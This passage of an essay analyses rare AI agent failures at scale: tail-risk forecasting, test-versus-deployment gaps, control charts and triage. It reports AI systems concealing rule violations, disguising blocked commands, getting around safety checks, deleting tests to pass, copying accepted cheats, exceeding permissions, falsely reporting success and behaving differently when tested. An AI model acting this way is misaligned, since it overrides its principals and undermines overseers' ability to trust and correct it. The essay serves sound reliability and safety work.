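1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
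4. Extend the line to the point where that share is $1/n$, for a deployment of $n$ queries.

The score at that point, and the elicitation probability that corresponds to it, are

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a} \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints the first formula with a minus sign before $b$, apparently by mistake, since its previous line has a plus.) $Q_p(n)$ is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries, because only one query in $n$ should have an elicitation probability above it.

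The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the relationship in step 3 approximately linear among the highest scores.

The line means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the worst probability by the same number. Suppose the company measures how often its agent deletes tests on 1,000 different tasks. The task at the top 1% has a deletion probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst task has $10^{-4}$, so the exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 tasks will have a probability of $10^{-2.67}$, about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 will have $10^{-1.78}$, about 1 in 60.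 A customer who runs that last task every day would lose a test about every two months.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these experiments, they computed the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. They based forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, that rose to 86%.

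The tail method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by more than three on average, so the method is usually close but sometimes very wrong. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

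In another experiment, closer to the behaviour of agents, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer in deployment was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is modest, and a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it does with real tools.

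They also forecast the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one bad response when each of $n$ queries gets a single answer:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The risk of at least one failure across all queries can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit one. With 500,000 queries, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the risk is 99.3%. Someone who reran any one of those queries a thousand times would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

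Jones and colleagues note that their forecasts depend on only ten data points, so they vary with the choice of evaluation queries. They also note that their experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the evaluations, and that their method assumes real queries come from the same distribution as test queries, which is unlikely if attackers adapt or customers find new uses.

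For agents, the number of runs required is a further obstacle. Whether an agent deletes a test depends on a long series of actions, so an evaluator can't get the probability from a single computation and would have to repeat the task. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of runs, and doing that for 1,000 tasks would take more runs than the deployment itself. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst, which would avoid most of these runs but still leave many to do.

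Researchers in 2026 have worked on making these estimates more efficient and better defined. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harm for each query more efficiently, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst unseen query. Its test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, randomly split into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. Paraphrases of the same request presumably appeared in both sets, so this was easier than forecasting new requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) produces estimates for single rare events that could be used as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) warns against using a search for extreme failures as a substitute for such estimates. A search shows where a model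 fails, but not how probable the failure is among the prompts people send.

None of these methods can predict a failure that left no trace in the evaluation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* calls this a hidden mode, and derived the formula above because of such cases. For example, the agent might delete whole folders, but only in projects that use an unusual storage system. If none of the company's 1,000 tasks uses that system, the ten worst scores all come from ordinary projects, and a line extended from them predicts only how badly ordinary projects can go.

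### Rates in testing and in use

The easiest premise to doubt is that failures are at least as common in use as in testing. Test conditions are artificial, and evaluators often choose tasks because they are likely to cause failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of such tests may be far rarer in ordinary use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's predictions of how often a new model would misbehave with the rates observed after release. To make the predictions, OpenAI took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those in real use.

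The simulation's worst miss for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate of what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. In ten million conversations, that is the difference between 170 cases and 3,520. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although it did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

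Models can also recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of the runs from every ordinary evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will fail more often in use than in testing. The newest example, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), is Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. The company's analysis of the model's internal state suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

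So the premise is too strong, but a weaker version is enough for the argument. If the company's agent deletes tests only a tenth as often in use as in testing, ten million runs would still produce about ten deletions. To dismiss the failure, a developer would have to show that the rate in use is several orders of magnitude lower than in testing, and the comparisons at OpenAI give little reason to expect that.

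The average rate may also mislead customers who use an agent for unusual work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Suppose only one run in 20,000 happens under conditions like these, and the model never misbehaves otherwise. Its overall failure rate would be about 1 in 100,000, but someone who used it only for such exercises would see a failure in about one run in five.

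### How often developers see serious misbehaviour

The scale argument would be of little interest if the rare failures were all minor. The best evidence about their severity comes from developers' own monitoring. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the document that describes the model's testing, Anthropic reports that earlier versions sometimes took an action they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. This happened in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, or 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives similar figures for other behaviours:

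| Behaviour | Reported rate | Most cases in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier versions: hiding a rule violation | Below 0.001% of interactions | 100 |
| Mythos Preview: getting around a restriction | Below 0.01% of completions | 1,000 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier versions: clear dishonesty | Below 0.0002% of completions | 20 |
| Mythos Preview: unauthorised transfer of data | Below 0.0002% of completions | 20 |
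| Opus 5: getting around a safety check or network restriction | Below 0.01% of completions | 1,000 |
| Opus 5: giving a misleading account of how it reached an answer | Below 0.01% of completions | 1,000 |

The last column is simple multiplication and doesn't describe any real deployment. The reported rates are upper limits, so the true numbers may be much lower. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Claude Code found clear cases of hidden rule violations in fewer than one transcript in a million, and none with the final version of Mythos Preview. But the monitoring can miss cases, and it covers Anthropic's own use. Anthropic warns that concealment may be more common where the model has more obvious opportunities for it.

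Failures are more common per run than per completion, because a completion is normally one reply by the model and an agent may write a hundred of them in a run. If 1 completion in 10,000 involves an attempt to get around a restriction, and these attempts are independent, about 1% of hundred-completion runs contain one. A customer who starts 50 such runs a day would have a run with an attempt about every two days on average.

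A failure rate can depend heavily on what the investigator counts, as a series of incidents that Anthropic disclosed from July 2026 onwards shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It later found the fourth among relevant transcripts that the search had left out. A wider search of 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to security, found the same four cases and no others as serious, a rate of 1 in 120 million. Both rates are correct, but only the first is useful to someone who runs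 security evaluations.

These reports don't show a clear trend. The limit for getting around restrictions was 0.01% in both April and July, and Anthropic says Opus 5 did it about as often as Mythos 5, although Opus 5 scored better in simulated audits. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. In September, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the security incidents. Those incidents changed the company's overall judgment even though they involved only a handful of runs and had no visible effect on any average.

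The rare failures varied widely. When a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite warnings to be careful. Another early version published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. The card for Opus 5 mentions cases during training where the model edited or deleted tests to pass, but gives no rate.

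Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use the model widely, and the worst behaviours appeared only afterwards. One reason it gives is that many of these behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts. Another reason, separate from scale, is that the test included too few of the long working sessions in which these behaviours occurred.

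Improving a model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of failures. If a new version halves the failure rate but customers run it four times as often, they will see twice as many failures. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest misalignment risk of its models. People would give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely.

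### Failures that spread from one agent to another

The calculations so far treat failures as independent. That may not be true when agents work together, because one agent's faulty output can become input for the others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, and were instructed to report the fault instead. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

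Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of that gap may come from the problems rather than the neighbours, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will presumably tempt its neighbours too. Experiments that changed only the shared record provide better evidence. With GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86%.

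If each failure prompts 0.5 more failures on average, and those prompt others at the same rate, 100 original failures become 200. If each prompts more than one, the number grows until nearly every agent that can see the cheat has copied it. Clustering also makes a rare failure harder to find in advance. Suppose ten million runs contain 100 failures on average, but they always come in groups of 50. The company should expect two groups, and has a 14% chance of getting none. An evaluation of 3,000 runs will miss them 99.9% of the time, compared with 97% if the failures occurred independently. An evaluation that tests each agent alone can't detect any spread.

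Vaid's results don't establish that a 1-in-100,000 failure would spread like this. Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and every task gave the agents the same strong reason to copy it. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Still, a developer whose agents share their work can't simply multiply a failure rate from solo tests by the number of runs.

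### Retries, checks and harm that stays done

Retries and checks can make many rare failures harmless. If the company restores the original tests after every run and repeats any run that deleted one, a check that catches 99% of deletions cuts the expected number left uncaught from 100 to 1. The last premise of the scale argument is false for failures that someone can both detect and reverse.

A check that catches 99% of ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer of the failures that an agent has tried to conceal, and those may matter most. A retry also can't undo effects outside the run. It can produce a correct version of the code, but people may already have read a document that the first attempt published.

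Checks that act before the agent does are more useful against irreversible harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. In one of the reported cases, an early version tried to disguise a command that a safety check had just blocked, and a further check blocked it again. The attempt counts as misbehaviour, but it did no harm. The two chances may not be independent, though. Anthropic sees the main danger from rare misaligned actions in situations that reliably trigger such an action and also happen to offer a good opportunity for it. (Its later *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.)

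Vaid also found a problem with checks that reject a failure but leave it where other agents can read it. An AI reviewer examined 172 cheats and approved only one. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them went on to cheat themselves. Removing rejected work from the record might prevent this, but Vaid hasn't tested it.

Successes can outweigh some irreversible failures. If each of ten million runs is worth $10 to customers, the agent produces $100 million of value. If 1 in 100,000 runs fails, there are 100 failures, and the benefits exceed the costs as long as the average failure costs less than $1 million. A missing test costs far less than that. By this calculation, most kinds of failure that occur at this rate are acceptable. But the calculation assumes that the people who benefit also bear the losses. When an agent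 breaks into the systems of an organisation that never used it, other people's working code doesn't compensate that organisation. The calculation also doesn't hold if a single failure could cost more than all the successes are worth.

### Limited attention

A company that accepts this argument still can't investigate every rare failure. If its agent has 20 kinds of rare failure, each occurring once in 100,000 runs, ten million runs will produce about 2,000 cases. Automated screening can narrow the search. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. But such a search works only for kinds of failure that someone has already decided to look for.

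Frequency is a poor basis for deciding which failures to fix first. Suppose a company's agent deletes a test in 1 run out of 1,000 and wipes a customer's database in 1 out of a million. In ten million runs, it deletes 10,000 tests, and if each takes an hour to restore, customers lose 10,000 hours. It wipes only ten databases, but if each causes 5,000 hours of work, customers lose 50,000 hours. The company should fix the database failure first, even though deleted tests are a thousand times as common.

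A failure seen in testing may do less harm than the same failure in deployment. An agent that shuts down every evaluation when asked to stop one wastes some computing time, but the same mistake on a hospital's servers would be far more serious. A company that has seen such a failure once in 3,000 runs knows only that ten million runs would bring somewhere between 80 and 19,000 more. If 80 would be unacceptable, the company doesn't need a better estimate before it starts looking for the cause.

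## When "stochastic" is an acceptable diagnosis

A company that can't investigate every rare failure has to close some cases without finding a cause. Manufacturers have had this problem for much longer. A factory that makes millions of telephones will always make some bad ones, and its engineers need a rule for deciding when to look for a cause. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories set out such a rule in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), and it gives "stochastic" a testable meaning.

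### Chance causes and assignable causes

Shewhart asks the reader to write the letter "a" several times, as identically as possible. The copies differ because of the paper, the pencil, and more other influences than anyone could list. Yet they stay within a certain range, and one person's letters remain distinguishable from another's. Shewhart calls any unknown cause a chance cause. As long as the same chance causes are at work, the earlier letters show how much the next one is likely to vary, though nobody can predict it exactly.

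An assignable cause, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material, is outside that constant set. It makes results vary more than they otherwise would, and engineers can find and remove it.

In these terms, "it was stochastic" should mean that the failure came from a stable process with a known rate. Suppose the coding agent deletes the failing test in a steady 5% of runs. The next 1,000 runs should contain about 50 deletions, and almost certainly between 29 and 71. If they contain 90, the diagnosis was wrong. An engineer who calls a failure random without giving a rate has made no prediction that later runs could contradict.

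Shewhart thought that only experience could justify the method. In one case, researchers made 204 measurements of a new insulating material after removing every cause of variation they knew of. They averaged the measurements in groups of four, and several averages fell outside the calculated limits. The researchers then found and removed several more causes. Every average in a new series fell within the limits, and considerably more research found no more causes.

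### A control chart of nightly failures

A control chart plots results over time between two limits. For a proportion such as a failure rate, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits as

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the average failure rate and $n$ is the number of runs in each batch. Suppose the company runs its agent 400 times every night, and 5% of runs have failed over the past few months. The limits are then 1.7% and 8.3%, so any number of failures from 7 to 33 is within them.

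| Night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 18 | 22 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 19 | 15 | 37 | 23 | 20 |

Night 5 had 40% more failures than average, but a stable process produces such nights fairly often, so a search for what was special about it would probably find nothing. Night 8 was outside the limits. A stable process would produce a night like that only about once in 440, so the company should find out what was different, even though the problem seems to have gone away by night 9.

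The limits depend on the number of runs, as two of Shewhart's products illustrate. Both averaged about 1% defective over the year, and each had a month when about 3% were defective (15 of 498 items for the first product, 3 of 99 for the second). Only the first product's result lay outside its limits, because 3 defective items out of 99 could easily occur by chance.

Small batches also make a chart insensitive. If the company ran its agent only 20 times a night, up to three failures would be within the limits. If the failure rate then doubled to 10%, each night would have a 13% chance of exceeding the limits, compared with 86% at 400 runs a night.

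### Why reacting to every failure makes things worse

In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), the statistician W. Edwards Deming describes 20 production workers whose output was, on average, 2% defective. Some workers made more defective items than others, but all 20 results were within the limits. Blaming the worker with the most defects would have been a mistake, because someone always has the most. Only the managers could lower the 2%, by changing something that affected everyone, such as the materials, the machines or the lighting. So a stable process isn't necessarily a good one, although Deming adds that accepting it can sometimes be the best choice.

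Deming's word for adjusting a stable process in response to single bad results is tampering. The Deming Institute describes an experiment that demonstrates it, in which someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a target and moves the funnel after each drop to make up for the miss. Suppose a drop misses by a random amount $e_1$. The person moves the funnel by $-e_1$, and the next drop has its own random error $e_2$, so it lands at $e_2 - e_1$. If the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the result is

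$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

which is twice what it would have been if the person had left the funnel alone. Students who fired a catapult at a target had the same trouble, as Shraim reports in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*. Their shots varied most when they adjusted the catapult as they went along. They varied much less after the students had agreed on one way to hold and launch it and had stopped it from moving.

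A developer who adds a line to the agent's prompt after every failure is tampering in much the same way. Each new instruction may worsen performance on other tasks, as the one asking Claude Code for shorter messages did. It also creates a new version of the agent whose failure rate nobody has measured. The arithmetic is different, though, because a new instruction doesn't shift later runs by the size of the last error.

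An investigator can therefore mistake chance for an assignable cause, or an assignable cause for chance. According to Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025), Deming taught that anyone can always avoid one of these mistakes, but nobody can always avoid both. Shewhart's limits are a compromise meant to keep their combined cost low. That works well when one defective telephone costs about as much as another. But an agent's failures range from a misplaced comma to a wiped database, so a company needs more than a chart to decide which ones to stop investigating.

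### Conditions for accepting the diagnosis

A company can reasonably accept "it was stochastic" if it meets five conditions:

- Someone has read the trajectory.
- Someone has checked the harness, the environment and the grader for faults.
- The company has estimated the failure rate, with an interval.
- The rate is stable across versions, hardware and time.
- The expected harm is tolerable, or a check stops the failure before it does harm.

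All of the conditions are necessary because a failure can meet any four of them and still be one that the company shouldn't dismiss.

An agent using the model Llama 3.3 70B failed a login task on a practice website in 34 of 89 runs (38%, with an interval of 29% to 49%). The results of eight sessions were consistent with a constant failure rate, the grader checked the page itself, and a failed login on a practice site harms nobody. In every failure with a recorded sequence of steps, the agent logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked it. A developer who hadn't read the trajectories might wrongly conclude that the agent sometimes can't manage the login form.

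The agent's own final message can't replace the trajectory. After logging itself out, the agent reported success. The developer of this test also ran two other models on four tasks, 20 times each, for 160 runs. In 91 of those runs the agent failed but reported success, and in none did it report that it had failed. A company that relied on these reports would have recorded a stable failure rate of zero. However, when the developer cut off the session halfway through the login, one of the models reported this in 18 of 20 runs.

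The second condition is needed because a grader can reject correct solutions, as the one in the Terminal-Bench database task did. Suppose such a grader fails an agent in a steady 30% of runs, although the agent solves the task every time. The trajectories look fine, the company has measured the rate precisely, and the failures do no harm. If the company calls these failures stochastic, it will underrate the agent by 30 percentage points.

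Without an interval, a company may mistake a rough guess for a known rate. Suppose its customers would tolerate any failure rate below 10%. One failure in 20 runs isn't enough evidence that the rate is acceptable, since the interval calculated earlier extends to 25%. Ten failures in 200 runs would give the same estimate of 5%, but with an interval of about 2.4% to 9.0%, which is entirely below the limit.

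A narrow interval can still mislead if the rate has changed. If the agent failed in 60 of 3,000 runs before a model update and 240 of 3,000 after it, the pooled rate is 5%, with an interval of about 4.5% to 5.6%. That interval contains neither the 2% rate before the update nor the 8% rate after it. A measured rate applies only to the version that produced it, and it can't be measured again once that version is unavailable. The provider withdrew the login agent's model while the developer was still studying the failure.

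A failure can be completely random and still be unacceptable. If an agent wipes a database in a steady 1 of every 100,000 runs, and nobody can find anything that distinguishes the bad runs, "stochastic" is an accurate description, but that is no reason for the company to leave the agent's permissions as they are. Milletarì and Kundu give a similar warning about their methods for estimating success rates, which can support an evaluation of how severe the failures are but can't replace it.

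Even a failure that meets all five conditions may have a cause that someone will find later. If the company accepts the diagnosis, it stops asking what was special about this run, but it can still lower the failure rate by changing the system, as Deming's managers could.

### What one severe act establishes

Suppose an agent wipes a customer's database, and the company confirms from the database's log that the agent issued the command. The company then repeats the task 1,000 times without another deletion. Those runs help estimate how often the agent wipes databases, but they can't show that it never does, because it has already wiped one.

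This matters because developers often rely on such claims when they give an agent permissions. A team might let an agent delete data because it assumes the agent would never do so without being asked. One confirmed case disproves that assumption, so the team should reconsider the permission immediately, even if the rate turns out to be one in a million.

Once someone has observed an act, the sceptic's objection that almost any act has a nonzero probability is weak. If the agent wiped a database only once in a trillion runs, the chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs would be 3 in a billion.

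The failure must be confirmed as the agent's, because a fault in the harness or another program might have deleted the data. The confirmation has to come from records such as logs and the files left behind, and doesn't require reproducing the failure. It shows only that this version of the agent can delete data under the conditions of that run, and doesn't explain why it did.

Developers also can't count on undoing a severe act. Zhuang and colleagues' recovery system can restore the files in an agent's workspace but can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services.

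### Restarting a failed run partway through

A checkpoint saves the agent's messages and the state of its environment at some step of a run. An investigator can restart the agent from the checkpoint many times, with fresh randomness, and count how often it fails. This can reveal the conditions under which a seemingly random failure occurs.

Suppose the coding agent deletes the test in 1.8% of runs, so that 50 reruns from the beginning have a 40% chance of showing no deletions. Now suppose that in 2% of runs the agent's search happens to turn up an old note describing the test as obsolete, and that 90% of those runs end with the deletion:

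$$0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.018$$

The company restarts the bad run 20 times from the point just after the agent read the note, and about 18 of those runs end with a deletion. It then restarts the run from just before the search, and nearly all of those runs are fine. Chance may still determine whether the agent finds the note, but once it does, a deletion is almost certain.

The company can also test a repair with far fewer runs by restarting each version from just after the agent read the note. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair halves the rate of deletions, it would need about 16 restarts of each version, compared with about 2,600 full runs of each. It would still have to check separately that the repair doesn't make the agent find the note more often.

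Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied this method to real coding agents. They ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and chose failed runs from tasks that the agent had solved two to six times, so a rerun could easily have succeeded. They rebuilt the environment's state at many steps of each failed run, restarted the agent from there, and estimated its chance of success from that step as the share of restarts that succeeded.

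In one run, an ordinary file search led the agent to the wrong part of the code. When the run was restarted from just before the search, it succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, but from just after the search it succeeded in none of 32. The agent hadn't yet broken anything, and no error message had appeared. In 35 of the 47 failed runs analysed, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit.

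However, only 17 of the 47 failures had a single drop that accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the agent's chances declined gradually over many steps. Those failures are closer to chance in Shewhart's sense, since many small influences contributed to them.

The study also suggests that someone who reads a trajectory can see what the agent did, such as clicking "Logout", but may be wrong about which step led to the failure. Four AI judges read the failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. At 64 of the 95 marked steps the researchers tested, the agent's chances of success didn't drop. A human reader did little better, with no drop at 5 of 10 tested steps.

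Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make a similar argument in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They say that evidence that something earlier in the run caused the failure should include restarts in which only that thing is different. Several recent systems do something like this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose one step again and measures how the results shift. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries corrected versions of a step and counts the step as a cause if at least one of them turns the failure into a success.

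With an agent that samples its text, one such success is weak evidence. If 40% of restarts would succeed with the step unchanged, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three attempts will succeed by luck. The investigator therefore also needs restarts with the step unchanged. Even an effective correction may not identify the original cause, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) acknowledges about its own scoring. For example, the company could prevent the deletion by write-protecting the tests, but the agent would still have treated the old note as true.

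### A triage procedure and the records it needs

The following order puts the cheap steps first and protects evidence that later steps might destroy:

1. Save the run before repeating anything, because a rerun can overwrite files and servers delete old logs.
2. Confirm the failure by checking the outcome itself and running the grader again on the saved files.
3. If the act was severe, remove the permission that made it possible, or put a check in front of it, before going on.
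4. Read the trajectory and write down several possible causes, including dull ones such as a timeout.
5. Look for other runs that failed at the same time, on the same machine or with the same error.
6. Repeat the task a number of times fixed in advance, on different machines and days, and recreate any unusual condition of the original run.
7. If the failure is costly enough, restart the run from checkpoints on either side of the suspected step.
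8. Add the failure to a chart of failures of the same kind, and compare the rate across versions and hardware.
9. Write down the decision, the rate and its interval, the version they apply to, and what would reopen the case.

An investigator who finds a faulty grader at step 2 can repair it and stop. If the investigator completes the procedure without finding a cause, the company will have the evidence it needs to judge the five conditions. The company should reopen the case if the model version changes or a night's results fall outside the limits.

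All this depends on records that someone has to start keeping before the failure happens:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Full trajectory, with tool results | Reading the run and restarting it |
| Versions of the model, harness, prompt, task and grader | Tying the rate to one system |
| Seeds, and how far the run had got in each random sequence | Restoring a checkpoint exactly |
| Server identity, load and time | Finding conditions that failed runs share |
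| Files the agent left behind | Checking the outcome and the grader |
| Total number of runs, including successes | Calculating a rate |

The last of these is easy to forget. Deming visited a plant that recorded how many defective items each worker had made but not how many items they had made in total, so nobody could work out a defect rate. Huo and colleagues recommend keeping trajectories for at least the duration of the planned rollout and indexing them by task, date and outcome.

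A seed alone may not be enough to restore a checkpoint. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. They restored exact copies of 24 saved states, each with the correct seed. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The restored runs had started their random number sequences from the beginning, while the original runs were already partway through theirs. Restoring the position in the sequence removed every difference. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because they all matched.

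Investigators should also decide what counts as reproducing a run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in a simulated world of apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the original run in printed output, database contents and verdict. When the comparison ignored printed output, 66 matched. Most output differences were in the expiry times of login credentials, which had no effect on the final database state. But an agent that read a different message might have acted differently, so ignoring the output is safer when replaying fixed actions than when restarting an agent.

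A run can't always be restored exactly. Shen and colleagues could restore only 74% of the runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed every time.

### What an investigation is worth

Suppose an agent will make $N$ more runs before the company replaces it. It fails in a fraction $p$ of them, each failure costs $c$, and an investigation would prevent a fraction $f$ of the failures. The investigation is worth its price $I$ if

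$$N \times p \times c \times f > I$$

Take two failures of the same agent, which will make 100,000 more runs. In 2% of runs it formats a date wrongly, and someone spends a minute correcting it. The company has also seen it delete a customer's database once in 3,000 runs. As calculated earlier, one failure in 3,000 runs is compatible with rates from about 1 in 540 to 1 in 120,000. The table uses the lowest of these and assumes that an investigation costs $6,000 and on average prevents half of the failures:

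| | Formatting slip | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 50 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Expected failures in 100,000 runs | 2,000 | 0.83 |
| Cost of each | $0.50 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | about $42,000 |
| Loss an investigation would prevent | $500 | about $21,000 |

The company should leave the formatting slip alone, although it is 2,400 times as common as the deletion. Investigating the deletion is worth more than three times what it costs, even at the lowest plausible rate. At the observed rate of 1 in 3,000, the expected loss from deletions would be about $1.7 million.

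A check may be worth spending money on before an investigation. If requiring a person's approval for every deletion costs $2,000 and prevents 95% of the losses, it prevents about $40,000 in losses at the lowest rate, and the company can install it the same day. The remaining loss would be about $2,100, too little to justify the investigation. At the observed rate, however, the remaining loss would be about $83,000, and the company should do both. The company should therefore install the check first, then pay for a better estimate of the rate.

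These answers depend on how many runs the agent will make. Above 1.2 million, the formatting slip would be worth investigating too. The cost $c$ should also include losses to people outside the company.

### Objections

Even with these priorities, the company can't investigate every failure. An agent that fails in 5% of ten million runs produces 500,000 failures, too many to read. But the company can apply the conditions to a kind of failure rather than to each case. Once it has read a few dozen formatting slips and measured their rate, it can count new ones and look again if the count goes outside the limits. However, a new problem that produces the same symptom as an old one may be counted with it and go unnoticed. Huo and colleagues recommend that experts regularly inspect a sample of trajectories, which would help to catch such problems.

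The method also requires many restarts. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 for each failed run, including about 55 used only to test the judges. An investigator who already suspects one step can use far fewer, since the comparison around the file search took 64.

A more serious worry is that people and AI judges see patterns in noise. When Shen and colleagues included ten successful runs without labeling them as successful, the two newest judges marked a mistake in eight. With a second, weaker agent, they marked a mistake in all ten. An investigator who expects to find an error in a long trajectory will usually find something that looks like one.

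Measured rates can be just as misleading, because they vary between sessions even when the underlying rate is constant. In six sessions of ten runs, the login agent failed 2, 4, 1, 5, 6 and 4 times, and in two other sessions it failed in 4 of 9 runs and 8 of 20. These results are consistent with a constant rate of 38%, although the developer took the range of 10% to 60% as a sign that the rate was changing. At 38%, the control limits for ten runs are 0% and 84%, and all six ten-run sessions fall within them. A chi-squared test, which compares the differences between sessions with what chance would produce, gives 7.6, close to the average of 7 for a constant rate.

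Searching through records for a cause can also turn up false ones. If an investigator compares good and bad runs on 20 irrelevant conditions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The remedy is to treat any such finding as a guess and test it on new runs or restarts. It also helps to include unlabeled successful runs among those given to whoever reads the transcripts. If the same "mistake" appears in the successful runs, it probably didn't cause the failure.

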